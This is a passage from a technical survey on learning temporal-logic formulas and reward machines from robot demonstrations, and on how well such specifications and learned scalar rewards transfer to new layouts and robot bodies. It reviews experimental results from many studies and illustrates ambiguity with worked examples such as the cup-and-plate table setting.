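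| Robot moving between coloured zones | 62% | 87% | 93% |
| Flat world with overlapping regions | 59% | 58% | 97% |

In the coloured zones, DeepLTL also needed 23 to 42 per cent fewer steps than GCRL-LTL, which plans one subtask at a time. All three methods received the correct formulas and labels, so the comparison is fair in that respect. But none of them had to learn what the task was, and the comparison didn't include an agent with a learned scalar reward.

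Later papers disagree about how far ahead the policy needs to look. *One Subgoal at a Time* (2025) reports that a policy that considers only the current subgoal generalises better to complex new formulas than existing methods do. It attributes the difficulty of generalising to the many possible combinations of propositions, rather than to the structure of the formulas. *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (2026) gives the policy a Boolean formula for each transition of the automaton, which makes those combinations easier to represent. *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions* (2026) builds only the parts of the automaton the agent needs, so it can handle larger formulas. It leaves robots with unknown labelling functions to future work.

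These policies could make a learned specification much more useful, because a robot that inferred the right formula from a demonstration could carry out the task in a new layout immediately. The success rates above would then be an upper limit, since errors in the inferred formula would add to the policy's own failures.

### Learning the machine and the policy together

At least five methods learn a reward machine from an agent's experience and use it on the same task. One of them, JIRP, by Xu, Gavran and colleagues, starts with a guess at the machine and trains the agent with QRM. When a run earns rewards that don't match the guess, JIRP saves the run as a counterexample and looks for a small machine that fits all the counterexamples. The agent keeps the Q-function of each old state that has an equivalent in the new machine, so values carry over between guesses, but only within the same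 task. Xu, Gavran and colleagues suggest transfer between tasks as future work.

The tests of JIRP covered driving by right-of-way rules, errands in an office and crafting tasks in a Minecraft-like world. JIRP learned optimal driving within 100,000 steps, while the baselines still earned almost no reward after 2 million. It took up to 150,000 steps to learn the office errands, and the baselines had reached only 60 per cent of the best reward after 200,000.

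One baseline was Q-learning with the same labels and one bit per label, which recorded whether the agent had ever encountered that label. In the driving task, a car on ordinary roads has to stop for exactly one time step at each intersection. The "stopped" bit stays on after the first stop, so at later intersections the agent cannot use it to determine whether the car has already stopped there. Giving the baseline the same labels therefore did not make the comparison fair, because the baseline could not represent the task.

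JIRP also comes with a proof that it eventually finds an optimal policy, but the proof requires very long episodes. For the office's 9×12 grid, it requires at least 10³⁰ steps per episode, whereas the experiments used 1,000.

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Active Finite Reward Automaton Inference and Reinforcement Learning Using Queries and Counterexamples*, made the agent seek out sequences of events that would help identify the machine. Their method solved all five test tasks. JIRP solved only one in the time allowed, and a neural network method that used a history of past states solved none. On the task that both their method and JIRP solved, their method took about 4.0 million steps and JIRP took 4.5 million. This is a saving of about 11 per cent, although the paper gives its smallest improvement as 88.8 per cent.

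Other methods for this kind of learning rely less on perfect labels. *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies* (2022) allows for uncertainty in the labelling function, and *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* handles noisy observations.

*Hierarchies of Reward Machines* (Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues, 2022) comes closer to reusing a learned machine, because its machines can call one another. The agent first learns machines for simple tasks, then uses them as parts of machines for harder tasks. This way, it could learn some tasks for which learning a single flat machine was infeasible.

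A learned machine can also work perfectly in the source task without being correct. In one run of the driving task, JIRP's machine differed from the true machine but gave the same rewards for every sequence of events possible on that map. A new map could allow sequences for which the two machines give different rewards.

### Reusing a formula's structure in another gridworld

Apart from the formula experiments by Cho and colleagues and by Chou and colleagues, two studies here take a specification learned in one setting and reuse it in another. *Transfer of Temporal Logic Formulas in Reinforcement Learning* (Xu and Topcu, 2019) uses formulas with time limits. In its first source task, a robot in a 9×9 grid had to reach a green region, stay there for at least 4 time steps, and then reach a yellow region within 40 steps of the start. In the target task, the regions were in different places and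 the minimum stay was 5 steps. The robot did not know where the regions were and found out only at the end of a run whether it had succeeded.

The robot learned from its own attempts, not from demonstrations. After 10,000 episodes in each grid, it had succeeded 46 times in the source and 19 times in the target. An algorithm then looked for a formula that separated successes from failures, with a preference for strict formulas. For the source and target it found

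$$\Diamond_{[1,15]}\Box_{[0,4]}\,G^S \wedge \Diamond_{[21,39]}\,Y^S \quad\text{and}\quad \Diamond_{[5,18]}\Box_{[0,5]}\,G^T \wedge \Diamond_{[24,39]}\,Y^T.$$

The first formula means "at some time from 1 to 15, start a stay of 4 steps in region $G^S$, and at some time from 21 to 39, be in region $Y^S$". In the second formula, only the pattern of operators came from the source. The algorithm fitted all the regions and times to data from the target.

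The robot then translated the formula into an automaton with clocks, and it learned values for each stage of the task. It could also copy starting values from the source. For example, a cell two steps left of the new green region started with the values of the cell two steps left of the old one.

In the second pair of tasks, the robot earned rewards in green regions but had to keep returning to a blue region before a time limit ran out. The source was a 5×5 grid with one blue region, and the target was a 7×7 grid with two. The results in the two targets, averaged over ten runs, were:

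| Method | First task: episodes to best policy | Second task: episodes to first exceed a reward of 1,000 | Second task: episodes to best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No formula, memory of five states | 834,590 | not given | not reached in 2 million |
| Formula, no copied values | 13,850 | 1,540 | about 6,000 |
| Formula and copied values | 2,220 | 610 | about 6,000 |

In the first task, the formula reduced the number of episodes by a factor of 60, and the copied values reduced it by a further factor of 6, from 13,850 to 2,220. These counts must leave out the 10,000 episodes used to fit the formula in the target, since 2,220 is less than 10,000. With those episodes included, the copied values roughly halve the total, from 23,850 to 12,220. In the second task, the copied values helped the robot do well earlier but did not help it reach the best policy any sooner.

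The factor of 60 is weak evidence about transfer. The baseline had neither the inferred regions nor enough memory, since five states cannot record a wait that ended ten steps ago. Most of the formula's content also came from the target data. Xu and Topcu did not compare it with a formula learned from that data alone, so we can't tell how much the borrowed pattern contributed. The preference for strict formulas certainly mattered. Without it, the algorithm in the first task wrongly identified the whole bottom third of the grid as the yellow region, and the robot did not find the best policy in 2 million episodes.

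### From two checkpoints to six

An ordinary reward machine refers to particular objects, which makes it hard to reuse when their number changes. If the task is "visit every yellow checkpoint, then go to the goal", the machine has to track which checkpoints the agent has visited, which takes 4 states for two checkpoints and 64 for six. *FORM* (Ardon, Parac and colleagues, 2025) learns machines whose transitions can contain "all" and "any", so one transition labelled "all yellow checkpoints visited" covers any number of them.

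Their agent learned the machine for two yellow checkpoints from its own runs, which the environment marked as complete or incomplete. It then reused the machine in grids with four and six. Each machine state had its own policy, and the results depended on what happened to those policies:

| Reused policies | Four checkpoints | Six checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain only "visit all yellow" | Much faster than learning from scratch | Much faster than learning from scratch |
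| Retrain all policies | Moderately faster | Marginally faster |
| One shared policy for the whole machine | Failed to transfer | Failed to transfer |

The agent that learned from scratch had the same labels and learning algorithm, so this is a fairer comparison than the one with the five-state memory. It also eventually found the best policy, so transfer saved time but didn't improve the final result. The largest savings required someone to know in advance that the route to the goal still worked and only the checkpoint policy needed retraining. Without that knowledge, reusing the learned machine made little difference with six checkpoints.

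These experiments don't fully test the claim about learned specifications, because the agents did not learn from demonstrations and neither study included a learned scalar reward with the same labels and memory. In Xu and Topcu's tests, the target task also supplied its own reward, so the robot could correct a poor formula by trial and error. A robot that has only a demonstration from another kitchen would have no such reward, so its learned machine alone would have to define success.

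## Can a specification learned on one robot be used on another?

A policy trained on one robot arm usually can't run on another because it takes the first arm's joint angles and camera images as input and returns commands for that arm's motors. *What Transfers in Robot Learning* (2026) points out that robots with different numbers of links don't share these inputs and outputs. A formula or reward machine seems to avoid this problem because it refers only to events.

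This approach splits the task into two layers. An engineer can copy the upper layer, the specification, to a new robot unchanged. The lower layer consists of the labelling function, which detects events, and the skills that bring those events about. The engineer has to replace both to suit the new robot's sensors and body, so most of the difficulty is in the lower layer.

### Two arms and a drawer

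Suppose two robots, each an arm on a wheeled base, have to open a drawer and then put a cup in it. Both use the formula

$$\Diamond(\textit{open} \wedge \Diamond\,\textit{stored}),$$

which requires that the drawer is open at some point and that the cup is in it then or later. One robot has a long arm and a camera on the ceiling. The other has a short arm and a camera on its wrist.

The robot with the short arm may be unable to detect when the cup is stored. The cup blocks most of the camera's view while the robot carries it, so the robot can't tell whether the cup is inside the drawer or resting on the drawer's edge. If the labelling function never returns *stored*, the robot keeps trying after it has finished. If the function returns *stored* too early, the robot leaves the cup on the edge.

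The same robot may also be unable to perform a step. If the cup is at the back of a deep counter, the short arm can't reach it, so no sequence of actions satisfies the formula.

Moving a specification from the short arm to the long one can impose an order of steps that the long arm doesn't need. An open drawer keeps the base away from the counter, so the short arm may be able to reach the cup only while the drawer is shut. In every demonstration, it therefore moves the cup to the front of the counter before opening the drawer. A learner could easily conclude that the task requires this order. The long arm can reach over the open drawer, but the learned specification would still require it to move the cup first, and it couldn't complete the task if the front of the counter were full. Qadri and colleagues similarly showed that a learned constraint can include the demonstrator's stopping distance.

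### From a hand or a dog to a robot

Direct tests are rare. None of the studies here learns a formula or reward machine on one robot and runs it on another, although Anwar and colleagues transferred a learned wall constraint from the Ant to the Point. *Video2STL* (Atasever, Azbijari and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, learning formulas from videos of people and animals and using them to train robots.

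In their method, a vision-language model, which processes both images and text, lists the events in a video and their order. The model may use only a fixed vocabulary, such as *grasped*, *released* and *at goal*, and must flag anything important that the vocabulary can't express. It then turns the list into formulas without numbers, such as how close counts as "near" or how long a step may take. The method fits these numbers to some of the target robot's successful runs and uses other successful runs to discard formulas they don't satisfy. The remaining formulas provide a reward for training.

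A simulated arm learned four tasks, each from one video of a person. On average, it reached the goal at some point in 85.8 per cent of runs and was still there at the end in 67.0 per cent. With hand-written rewards, the figures were 81.5 and 59.5 per cent. With rewards a language model wrote from a text description, they were 65.0 and 42.3 per cent.

The worst result came from a wrong threshold in the labelling function. The robot had to stand a peg upright, let go of it and leave it standing. The fitted threshold counted the peg as upright if it leaned by up to 15.9 degrees, but the peg tips over beyond 11.8. The robot succeeded at some point in 59 per cent of runs, but the peg was still standing at the end in only 5 per cent. The formula had the right steps in the right order, so correcting the threshold might have fixed the problem.

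For a simulated four-legged robot, one model, GPT-5.6, proposed 11 formulas based on a video of a dog on a treadmill. Atasever and colleagues dropped one because their reward code couldn't evaluate its proposition, and six more because an existing trotting controller for the robot didn't satisfy them reliably. The remaining four required diagonal pairs of legs to touch the ground together and swing together, the body to stay steady, and at least two feet to stay on the ground.

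The robot then matched every commanded speed from 0.3 to 2.1 metres per second. But its reward also included terms for matching the commanded speed, which was the measure of success, so we can't tell how much the formulas contributed. Formulas from another model, Gemini 3.1, all passed the filter, yet the robot trained with them never matched commanded speeds of 1.9 metres per second or above. The reward settings also differed, so the formulas may not be the only cause.

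The robots in these experiments did have different bodies, but each target robot needed successful runs before it could use the formulas, so it already had to have a working controller. The comparison also provides little evidence about learned scalar rewards, because none of the baselines learned a reward from the same videos.

### Finding a motion that the new body can make

*Human2Any* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also learns from videos of people, and was tested on two physical robots. From each video, it keeps only how one object moves relative to another, such as how a cup tilts towards a bowl, and discards the hand's movement. A separate model for each type of robot, trained in simulation, proposes ways to grasp the object.

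The robot generates many combinations of grasps and object motions. It scores each combination by whether its arm can reach the required positions without a collision, and concentrates on the most promising ones. If its wrist would hit an obstacle, it can use another grasp or pour from a different side. In simulation, this scoring raised the success rate in unfamiliar layouts from 55 to 71 per cent.

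On a Franka arm, the method succeeded in 8 of 10 trials at pouring, 7 of 10 at hanging up a mug and 9 of 10 at sorting utensils. An imitation policy trained on 50 real-robot demonstrations per task succeeded in 8 of 30 trials overall. On the RBY-1, a humanoid on a mobile base, the method succeeded in 6 of 10 trials at pouring from a cup and 7 of 10 at using a roller.

This is good evidence that object motions can transfer from a person to a robot, but weaker evidence about specifications, because the experimenters supplied the sequence of steps and the method learned only how to perform them. The two robots also did different tasks, so the results don't show how well one learned task works on both. And the system can't detect during a run that a step has failed, so it lacks much of what a labelling function is meant to provide.

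### Checking for missing skills

Even when the events are the same, robots may differ in what they can do. Jaquier and colleagues give the example of a pair of industrial arms that can lift a 20-kilogram box and a humanoid that can carry only a quarter of that. Ideally, a robot would find out before starting a task that it can't complete it.

*LTL-Transfer* (Liu, Shah and colleagues, 2022) proposes a check of this kind for new tasks. The agent learns policies for some hand-written formulas and divides them into skills, one for each kind of transition in a reward machine. Each skill has a condition that must hold while it runs and one that it should achieve, as in "reach the axe without touching the wood". Given a new formula, the algorithm removes every transition that has no suitable skill. If no path to the end remains, the agent doesn't attempt the task.

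In a Minecraft-like gridworld, an agent trained on 50 formulas completed more than 90 per cent of 500 new ones and never broke a rule in a way that made success impossible. The single-policy method LTL2Action completed new formulas about as often as an agent that moved at random. However, Liu and colleagues trained LTL2Action on the same 50 formulas, and methods of this type normally train on far more.

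Liu and colleagues also tested the method on Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm, in a room divided into 25 cells. In simulation, the robot learned to take a book to desk A and juice to desk B. They then gave it ten new formulas, eight that it should complete and two that it should refuse. They report that it behaved as expected, but they don't say how many times they tried each task.

One of the eight tasks was to take the book to desk A and then the juice to desk B. One of the two refused tasks required the same sequence but also prohibited some early visits, such as reaching the juice before desk A. The robot had learned to fetch the book while avoiding desk A, but not while avoiding the juice, so it had no suitable skill for the first step.

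This experiment changed the tasks but used the same robot throughout. The check could still help on a different robot, because that robot could run it on the same formula with its own skills. It would first have to learn those skills and estimate how reliably each one works.

### Learning the events from images

In these studies, people supplied the vocabulary of events or the list of steps. *Reward Machine Inference for Robotic Manipulation* (Baert, Leroux and Simoens, 2024) learns the reward machine and its labelling function together from video. The demonstrations come from a programmed controller that makes a simulated Franka Panda arm stack blocks or put them in set places.

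An image network converts each frame into a list of numbers called features. Completed sub-goals tend to appear in more frames than other states, so a clustering algorithm finds large groups of similar frames and treats each group as a sub-goal, with a typical frame as its prototype. Each sub-goal has a proposition, which is true when the features of the current image are within a distance $\kappa$ of the prototype. The order in which the demonstrations reach the sub-goals determines the machine's transitions.

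With one to six demonstrations per task, the method found the correct machine for all five tasks. Agents trained with the method placed the blocks about as accurately as agents that were given the correct machine and the blocks' exact positions. Sometimes the image of a correct placement didn't match the prototype closely enough for the machine to advance, and the agent could remain stuck until the episode ended.

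Baert and colleagues did not change the robot, the camera or the task after learning the machine. The graph of steps could presumably work for another arm, but the propositions depend on images from one viewpoint. A new camera position would change the features, so the robot would probably need new prototypes. Even with the same arm, Baert and colleagues had to tune $\kappa$ for each task, using values from 1.9 to 3.0.

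Placing three blocks in any order took six demonstrations, one for each possible order. If the demonstrator had been physically unable to perform some of those orders, the machine would lack paths for them. A more capable robot using that machine would then be limited to the remaining orders unnecessarily.

### Detecting events by touch

Contact may be easier to reuse than images. In *From a Single Demonstration to a General Policy for Contact-Rich Manipulation*, the robot moves from one step to the next when it makes or breaks contact. To open a drawer, it grasps the handle, pushes it down until the drawer can move, and pulls. It doesn't need to know the handle's angle in advance, and it opened two drawers with different handle angles in all 20 trials.

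Learning a specification worked better than copying a path in a puzzle with three boards. The robot had to guide a part past pins inside each board. With a specification learned from one demonstration on the first board, it completed all 30 trials across the three. A method that adapted the demonstrated path to the board's position completed 9 of 10 trials on the first board and none of the 20 on the others.

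The robot still needed a person's help with some new objects. It learned to open one door lock but failed in all 20 trials with another that was taller and looked different. After two human corrections, it succeeded in all 20.

The objects, their positions and their shapes varied across the seven tasks, but the robot was always the same Franka Panda arm. Every object was kept within the arm's reach, so the experiments avoided one of the main problems a shorter arm would face. The method also relies on a force sensor in the wrist, so an arm without one would need another way to detect contact. The threshold for breaking contact varies by object and is 0.7 centimetres of movement for a door lock and 2 centimetres for a drawer.

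*Learning Forward & Reverse Skills from a Single Unfinished Demonstration* (Hu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the geometry of contact steps using screw motions, which combine turning around an axis with sliding along it. A robot can continue such a motion beyond the end of an incomplete demonstration, or reverse it to undo the task. The axis of a lock stays the same whichever robot turns the key, so this description might transfer to another arm. However, the method records the axis relative to the gripper, so a robot that holds the key differently would have to convert it. The experiments cover inserting pegs and batteries, opening locks and driving screws, but they don't test transfer to a different robot.

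### Policies that transfer without a formula

A robot can sometimes benefit from another robot's experience without an explicit specification. *What Transfers in Robot Learning* describes a 2025 study in which policies trained on about 1,000 simulated bodies could control two physical walking robots that were not included in the training.

*π0.7* (2026) presents a general-purpose robot policy that can fold laundry on UR5e arms, although most of its folding data came from lighter robots with different reach. On the UR5e, the policy used a vertical grasp that suited the arms better than the grasps in the source data. It therefore adapted its grasp to the new arms without a separate, hand-designed adaptation layer.

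Its performance improved significantly when another model generated images of the next sub-goal, leaving the policy to work out how to move. So even here, it helped to separate the goal of a step from its execution.

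## When does a learned formula or reward machine describe the demonstrations and not the task?

In the drawer example, the short arm's reach forced an order of steps that the task didn't require, and a learner could mistake that order for part of the task. A room's layout can have the same effect on a human demonstrator.

Suppose someone sets a place at a table five times. The cup is always nearer to the door where they come in, so they put down the cup first and the plate second, and the cup always reaches the table within six seconds. Let *cup* and *plate* be true at the moment each item is put down. At least four specifications fit all five demonstrations. The owner then swaps the items, so that the plate is near the door and fetching the cup takes ten seconds:

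| Specification | Formula | Result if the order doesn't matter | Result if the cup must come first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both items | $\Diamond\textit{cup} \wedge \Diamond\textit{plate}$ | Correct | Wrong order |
| Cup, then plate | $\Diamond(\textit{cup} \wedge \Diamond\textit{plate})$ | Longer route, and no way to finish the plate if the cup is missing | Correct |
| Nearer item, then the other | $\Diamond(\textit{near} \wedge \Diamond\textit{far})$ | Correct | Wrong order |
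| Cup within 6 seconds, then plate | $\Diamond_{[0,6]}(\textit{cup} \wedge \Diamond\textit{plate})$ | Impossible | Impossible |

Whether a learner returns "cup, then plate" or "both items" depends partly on how it assumes people choose the order when no rule sets it. If it assumes they choose at random, five cup-first runs have a probability of 1/32 without an order rule, so "cup, then plate" gets 32 times as much support as "both items". Shah and colleagues' scoring rule, which doubles the support for each extra clause that a demonstration satisfies, gives the same factor. But if the learner assumes that people fetch the nearer item first, and the cup was nearer in all five runs, then the runs are equally likely with or without an order rule and are not evidence for one. Chou, Ozay and Berenson's formula learner works in the second way, so it would leave out the order even if the task required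 it.

Human demonstrators do produce accidental orders, such as the fork before the spoon in the dinner-table experiment.

### Orders that nobody demonstrated

A task with more items can permit many more orders, and a learner may see only a few of them. *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations as Probabilistic Automata* (Baert, Leroux and Simoens, 2024) reduces the number of demonstrations needed by giving the automaton one state for each set of finished sub-goals. Two runs that finish the same sub-goals in different orders therefore end in the same state. Each transition's probability is based on how often the demonstrators took it, and the automaton accepts any sequence with a probability above zero.

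The method recovered all six valid orders from nine human demonstrations of building two stacks of two blocks. When the yellow block went missing during a run, the robot arm replanned twice and carried on with other steps. An automaton learned from the five cup-first runs would have no other step to take if the cup were missing.

Sharing states saves few demonstrations on short tasks. Three blocks in any order still take six demonstrations to cover every transition, one for each order. Four blocks have 24 orders but could take as few as 12 demonstrations. To share states, the method assumes that the order of finished steps never affects what should happen next. It also counts each sub-goal only once per run, so it can't represent a task that repeats sub-goals, such as a patrol.

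In *Learning specifications for reactive synthesis with safety constraints*, Watanabe, Renninger and colleagues (2026) ran a test similar to swapping the cup and the plate. A simulated underwater robot had to visit a shipwreck and a school of fish in either order, and the demonstrations favoured visiting the shipwreck first. From 1,000 demonstrations, the method recovered the correct automaton, with probabilities within 0.02 of the true ones. When the experimenters moved the fish onto the route to the shipwreck, the robot visited the fish first.

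This worked because the demonstrations included both orders, so the learner could treat the usual order as a preference. In the cup example, "plate first" never occurs, so it gets a probability of zero, which makes it forbidden.

### Merging too much or too little

Watanabe and colleagues use a more general technique called state merging, which has three steps:

1. Build a tree with a branch for each demonstrated sequence, and count how many demonstrations pass through each node.
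2. Consider pairs of nodes and merge them, along with everything that follows them, if the merged automaton passes a test. A setting controls how readily the algorithm merges.
3. Turn the counts on the remaining transitions into probabilities.

The automaton accepts only the demonstrated sequences if the algorithm merges no nodes, and it loses parts of the task if the algorithm merges too many. The cup demonstrations form a chain of three nodes: nothing placed, cup placed, and both placed. If the algorithm merges the first two, placing the cup leads back to the start and placing the plate completes the task, so the robot can leave out the cup.

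Watanabe and colleagues tried several settings for learning an automaton from the five gridworld demonstrations of Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, in which a robot must reach a charger, avoid lava and dry off after touching water. With the merge setting at 0.4, the automaton correctly required drying before charging. But it also required the robot to charge one step after leaving the drying tile, because the robot happened to do so in every demonstration that used the tile. On a map with no charger beside a drying tile, a wet robot could never finish. The original formula search had avoided this mistake because its grammar had no "next" operator.

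With the setting at 4, the automaton required only that the robot reach a charger, and it dropped the rules about lava and water. Watanabe and colleagues call the choice of setting an open problem. As a remedy, they write safety rules by hand and block any merge that would break them. This kept the automaton safe even at a setting of 4, but the hand-written rules included the drying rule that the demonstrations were meant to teach.

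They also reused a learned automaton on new maps and with a robot that could move only diagonally, and every plan met the requirements. However, they picked an automaton close to the true one, which an engineer who doesn't know the task can't do. They also sampled its training sequences from the true automaton, so the sequences were unlikely to contain coincidental patterns from a particular map.

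### What the propositions leave out

If the only propositions are *cup* and *plate*, no formula can express "nearer item first". The learner has to choose between a rule that fixes the order and one that ignores it, and neither describes what the person was doing. *Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, 2021) searches a very large class of automata, but they are all defined over a small set of predefined propositions, so a better search wouldn't solve this problem.

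Propositions can also encode the layout of the source environment. In Baert and colleagues' method, a sub-goal is a cluster of object positions that appear often in the demonstrations, such as "the red block is within a certain distance of this point". If the tower must stand at the other end of the bench, the same automaton will send the blocks to the old coordinates. If the demonstrator habitually sets a block down briefly in one spot, that spot could also become a sub-goal. Baert and colleagues chose by hand which features could define a sub-goal, which they list as a limitation.

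### What behaviour reveals about a reward machine

Even with perfect propositions and unlimited data, behaviour in one environment may not determine the reward machine. In *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies*, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025) work out what a learner can recover when it sees neither the rewards nor the machine's state.

The evidence comes from people behaving differently in the same place. Someone standing at the table with empty hands goes to fetch the plate if only the cup is down, but leaves if both items are. Write $\pi(a \mid s, \sigma)$ for the probability that the demonstrator takes action $a$ in state $s$ after a history of labels $\sigma$, and $\delta(\sigma)$ for the machine state that this history leads to. Then

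$$\pi(a \mid s,\sigma) \neq \pi(a \mid s,\sigma') \;\Rightarrow\; \delta(\sigma) \neq \delta(\sigma').$$

The learner collects all such pairs of histories and uses a logic solver to find the smallest machine that separates the two histories in each pair. It then infers the rewards with inverse reinforcement learning.

If the true machine has at most $u$ states, the learner needs the demonstrator's behaviour only for histories of up to $|S|u^2$ steps. The environment, the true machine and the learned machine have at most $|S|u^2$ combined states, so any longer history visits one of them twice, and cutting out the loop between the two visits doesn't change where the history ends. For a patrol of a 16-cell grid with four machine states, this bound is 256 steps, but six were enough in practice.

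The learned machine is guaranteed to be *policy-equivalent* to the true one, meaning both lead to the same best behaviour after every history that can occur in the source environment. They may differ after other histories. For example, if the plate always starts underneath the cup, nobody can put the plate down first, so a machine that rewards "plate first" is equivalent to one that punishes it. The difference matters only once the items are on separate shelves.

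The guarantee also assumes that the learner knows the demonstrator's action probabilities after every possible history, including histories with mistakes. With limited demonstrations, several machines can still fit. Shehab and colleagues counted them for two simulated block-stacking tasks, using runs of 20 steps. A count of two means that only the correct structure is left, because the solver counts it twice under different state names.

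| Demonstrations | Stack in a given order | Stack in order and avoid one arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | not given | 40 |
| 1,000 | 24 | 4 |
| 5,000 | 4 | not given |
| 100,000 | 4 | 4 |
| 1,000,000 | 2 | 4 |

The part of the reward machine that mattered most for safety was the hardest to learn. After a million demonstrations of the second task, the learner still couldn't rule out a machine that ignores the forbidden arrangement once the first target stack is complete. The demonstrator acts at random after reaching that arrangement, so it might take far more runs to produce the histories that distinguish this machine from the correct one.

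On 200 recorded runs of thirsty mice in a maze, the method found a plausible two-state machine, in which the mice first look for water and then explore or go home. But the policy from this machine was 2.66 away from the mice's estimated policy, compared with 2.97 for moving at random. The machine seems to capture the change in the mice's behavior after drinking, but not much else about how they moved.

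### Time bounds and the demonstrator's speed

The six-second limit in the cup example is the tightest one that fits the data. If the person sets the table a sixth time under the same conditions, that run has a one-in-six chance of being the slowest yet and breaking the limit. With four independent limits of this kind, the chance of breaking at least one is about half. A slower robot might break them every time.

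A learned formula can also include a lower time limit that the task doesn't have. Xu and Topcu's first learned formula required the robot to be in the yellow region at some time from step 21 to step 39, although the task set only an upper limit of 40 steps. A faster robot that finished the task and left the region by step 20 would violate the formula.

Shehab and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that repeating a label doesn't change the machine's state, so three steps in a room count the same as one. In the patrol task, this reduced the number of pairs the solver had to keep apart from 168,341 to 7,264, and the solver still found the true machine. The assumption would be wrong for a task like "stay in the green region for four steps".

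### Small errors in the labels

Strict learners can also lose a correct rule because of one bad label. If a labelling function wrongly reports *rug* in one step out of 1,000, five safe demonstrations of 100 steps each have a 39 per cent chance of containing at least one false report. Cho and colleagues' formula search gives a score of zero to any formula that rejects a demonstration, so a single false report would make it discard the correct rule "never on the rug". A method that tolerates some exceptions, like that of Shah, Kamath and colleagues, should cope better, since about nine in ten demonstrations would contain no false reports.

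Errors in estimated behaviour have a similar effect on reward machines. With few demonstrations, two histories can by chance seem to lead to different behaviour, and the solver tries to separate machine states that are really the same. Shehab and colleagues report that their strict solver found no solution even though fewer than 2 per cent of the pairs of histories were wrong. They replaced it with one that can ignore some pairs for a penalty.

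### Does a preference for simplicity help?

A common remedy is to prefer simple specifications. *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (2019) includes a prior in its problem definition, so some specifications start out more probable than others. *Learning Reward Machines* (2021) describes the option of choosing the smallest machine that reproduces the observed rewards.

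For the cup and plate, however, the smallest machine requires the accidental order. "Cup, then plate" needs three states: nothing placed, cup placed and both placed. "Both items" needs a fourth, for when only the plate has been placed. With six items, requiring a fixed order takes seven states, while allowing any order takes 64. Preferring the shorter formula doesn't help either, because the two formulas in the table have the same number of symbols.

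Shehab and colleagues found a similar problem in another stacking task. The true machine had four states, including separate states for success and permanent failure. The demonstrator moved at random after either outcome, so behaviour alone could not distinguish them. More than 1,000 machines with up to four states fitted the data. With a limit of three states, only one machine fitted, apart from copies with the states renamed, but it wasn't the true machine.

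Shah, Li and Shah's planning method keeps a probability for each formula, which avoids committing to one too early. A robot unsure about the order would put the cup first, because that satisfies both formulas. But the probabilities depend on the model of the demonstrator. If the two formulas start out equally likely, a learner that assumes random order ends up giving a 97 per cent probability to the formula that requires the cup first. A learner that assumes people fetch the nearer item first stays at 50 per cent, so it has a much better reason to ask whether the order matters.

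### Asking the demonstrator

The learner could swap the cup and plate and request one more demonstration. If the person brings the plate first, the order rule is wrong, but if they walk past the plate to fetch the cup, the order probably matters.

*Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* automates this choice for reward machines whose labelling function is also unknown. The method looks for two histories that lead to the same machine state in about half of the remaining candidates and to different states in the rest, then checks whether the demonstrator behaves differently after them. If so, it can discard the candidates in which both histories lead to the same state. If not, it can't discard any, because a demonstrator can behave the same way in two different machine states.

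In a 4×4 warehouse with a pickup point, a drop-off point and a danger zone, more than 150,000 candidate reward machines fitted the histories of up to three steps. When the method chose its questions, the better of its two versions found the true machine in all 15 trials by the time the histories were 12 steps long. Random questions had eliminated almost none of the candidates by 20 steps.

These results show that the choice of question matters, but a simulated policy gave the answers. A person couldn't do the same, because the method could ask about up to 250 pairs of histories in each of the nine rounds, and each answer had to include exact action probabilities.

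The active method of Xu and colleagues uses simpler questions, each about what reward a given sequence of events would earn. In their experiments, the agent had to find the answer by trying the sequence in the environment, but a person could answer yes or no if asked whether the plate may go down first.

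## How well do scalar rewards transfer when they are learned for that purpose?

Demonstrations leave scalar rewards ambiguous too, because many rewards fit one demonstrator's behaviour, and some of them produce the wrong behaviour when the dynamics change. But researchers have worked out which rewards fit the same behaviour and used this to design methods for finding a reward that transfers.

### A reward that fits only the source

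Suppose a robot stands on a cart at the kitchen door, in front of two buttons. The left button sends the cart to the sink and the right button sends it to the window. The cart then stays there. The true reward is 1 for each step at the sink and 0 everywhere else. With a discount factor of 0.9, staying at the sink is worth $1/(1-0.9) = 10$, so pressing left is worth $0.9 \times 10 = 9$ and pressing right is worth 0. The demonstrator presses left.

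A learner could also explain this with a reward of 9 for pressing the left button and nothing for being at the sink. The two buttons have the same values as before, so no demonstration in this kitchen can tell the two rewards apart. Then an electrician swaps the wires:

| | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Each step at the sink | 1 | 0 |
| Pressing left at the door | 0 | 9 |
| Source: value of left, right | 9, 0 | 9, 0 |
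| After the swap: value of left, right | 0, 9 | 9, 0 |

With the learned reward, the robot still presses left and ends up at the window.

The two rewards differ by *potential shaping*. Take any function $\Phi$ that assigns a number to each state, and replace the reward $r$ with

$$r + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $s'$ is the next state. Here $\Phi$ is 10 at the sink and 0 elsewhere. Over a whole run the added terms cancel, except for the one that belongs to the starting state, which no action can affect. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that shaping never changes the best policy. As Fu and colleagues explain, the trouble comes when the learned reward is a function of state and action only. The term $\Phi(s')$ then has the old dynamics built into it. The left button earns 9 because it used to lead to the sink.

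### Rewards that depend only on the state

One remedy is to learn a reward that doesn't depend on the action. Such a reward can't favor a particular button, so it fits the demonstrator's choice only if it is higher at the sink than at the window. After the swap, a robot that maximizes this reward goes to the sink.

Fu and colleagues built this restriction into adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL). A classifier learns to tell the demonstrator's steps from the learner's, while the learner tries to make its steps indistinguishable. The classifier's score for a step has the form

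$$f(s,a,s') = g(s) + \gamma\,h(s') - h(s).$$

The function $h$ captures the shaping, so $g$ represents the reward. In the target setting, the engineer keeps $g$ and discards $h$. If a learner instead uses one unrestricted function of state and action, it learns each action's advantage, which is how much worse the action is than the best one. In the cart example, the advantages are 0 for left and −9 for right, which amounts to an instruction to press left.

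Fu and colleagues prove that a state-only reward that explains the demonstrator's behavior transfers to all dynamics if the true reward is also state-only and the source dynamics meet a condition called decomposability. Conversely, they prove that any reward that transfers to all dynamics must depend only on the state.

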